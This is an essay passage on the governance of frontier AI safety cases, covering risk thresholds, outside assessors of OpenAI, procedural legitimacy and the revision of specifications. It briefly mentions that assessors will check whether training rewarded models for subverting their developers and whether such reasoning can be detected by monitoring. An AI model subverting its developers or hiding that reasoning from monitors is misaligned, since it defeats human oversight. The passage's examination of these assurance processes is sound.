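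OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, lists safety cases among the company's new processes. It describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

### Who sets the threshold, and who judges?

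A safety case has to show that a system is safe *enough*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. In the process it describes, the developer prepares the case, a third party reviews it, and the company's board or a regulator decides. Someone must also define which risks are unacceptable, and at present the developer often does.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An accident that killed 500 people would fall well below that threshold, although 500 is ten times the number in California's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI says that its safeguards also address less severe harms, and that it set a high bar to focus attention on the worst ones. This is a reasonable way to set priorities,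 but someone who thinks 500 deaths should trigger the strictest precautions would have grounds to dispute it.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave seven of twelve developers a score of zero on involving internal auditors, and found that discretionary language in companies' written commitments limited what regulators could verify. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, an assessor can't show that the company broke its promise without first settling what counts as appropriate.

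Outside assessors might be more impartial than a company's own staff. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study AI safety: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI described the work as complementing its safety cases.

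Apollo's task is the most like assessing a safety case, because it starts from specific claims, such as that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

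Critics doubt that the assessors will see enough. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them the kind of access an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the groups seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not neutral either, but anyone can check this complaint against the published terms.

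Assessors with limited access can't object to evidence they never see, so a safety case may appear undisputed only because the people most likely to dispute it haven't examined its weakest part. A lack of objections for that reason doesn't make its premises undisputed by the competent-judges criterion.

An industry-wide standard could stop each company from setting its own threshold. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. OpenAI has said it will work with other leading developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". But it also wrote, in a post covered by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, that decisions about AI that improves itself without human help must depend on "informed democratic choices". A body run by developers could agree on what counts as good evidence,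 but it would have a much weaker claim to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

### Legitimate decisions and correct ones

Even an ideal procedure can produce the wrong specification. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) distinguishes procedures that have an independent standard for the correct result from those that don't. A criminal trial is meant to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime, but a fair trial can still convict an innocent man. When people make a series of fair bets, there is no separate standard for who should end up with the money, so whatever distribution results is fair.

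A few safety rules are like the bets. Driving on the left is no safer than driving on the right until a country chooses a side, and then the chosen side is safer. Most safety specifications are more like the verdict. Even if the committee decides that a pump is safe whenever its rate stays at or below 4, the patient who needs 5 is still in pain. The decision can make it lawful or reasonable to use the pump without making the adequacy premise true.

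However, a good procedure can be evidence that the premise is true. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. This could justify deferring to a large panel about whether 4 units an hour is dangerous. It helps less if the panel members all relied on the same company's report, because their errors are not independent. It helps with a dispute about values only if one value judgement is correct and each panel member is more likely than not to find it, and the two sides disagree about whether that is so.

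### Disputed procedures and the chance to revise

People who disagree about a specification often disagree about who should choose it. A might want a committee of toxicologists, and B might want one that includes patients, since each can guess how the other's committee would vote. The hospital could appoint a third committee to choose between these two, but A and B could argue about its membership too. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that people disagree about procedures as well as justice, and that they need a way to act together despite this.

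In practice, the argument usually ends because people already accept an institution, such as a court or a parliament, enough to obey it. Car regulators have authority over the roads in their own countries. An AI model may affect people in every country at once, and no existing body has comparable authority over all of them.

The best reply to both objections is that people can revise what a procedure decides. B can see the value of a decision that B can challenge next year without believing that the committee is right, or even that it is the best possible committee. Recorded dissents help, because if B's warning proves correct, the committee can't claim that nobody foresaw the problem. Ammann wants version histories for specifications and tools that let many people edit them, which would make revisions easier.

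Proofs needn't prevent a procedure from changing what "safe" means. The RSS theorem holds for any permitted value of b_f, so a regulator could raise it from 6 to 8 without a new proof of the formula, though the software would need new settings. When a change does require a new proof, AI systems are increasingly able to write it.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed something similar for the most powerful systems. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, which people can adjust as confidence in safety techniques grows. They say society should decide how far to go, but leave open who would enforce the limits. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief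 scientist acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. If people use such figures to revise a limit, they could loosen it by mistake, or because a company wanted it loosened.

Revision also depends on someone noticing the harm. If the pump records every overdose and nobody records pain, the committee will have plenty of evidence for lowering the limit and none for B's minimum. A specification can influence which data people collect, so its omissions may persist through many revisions.

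Finally, revising a specification protects people only if they can still do it after the specification fails. A hospital can change the pump's limit after patients are harmed, although this doesn't help those patients. If a specification for a powerful AI system permits a catastrophe, there may be no committee left to amend it. People who fear this will want much stronger evidence before anyone first uses such a system, while those who think the danger is remote will be content to learn from experience. The two groups will therefore also disagree about how much protection revision provides.
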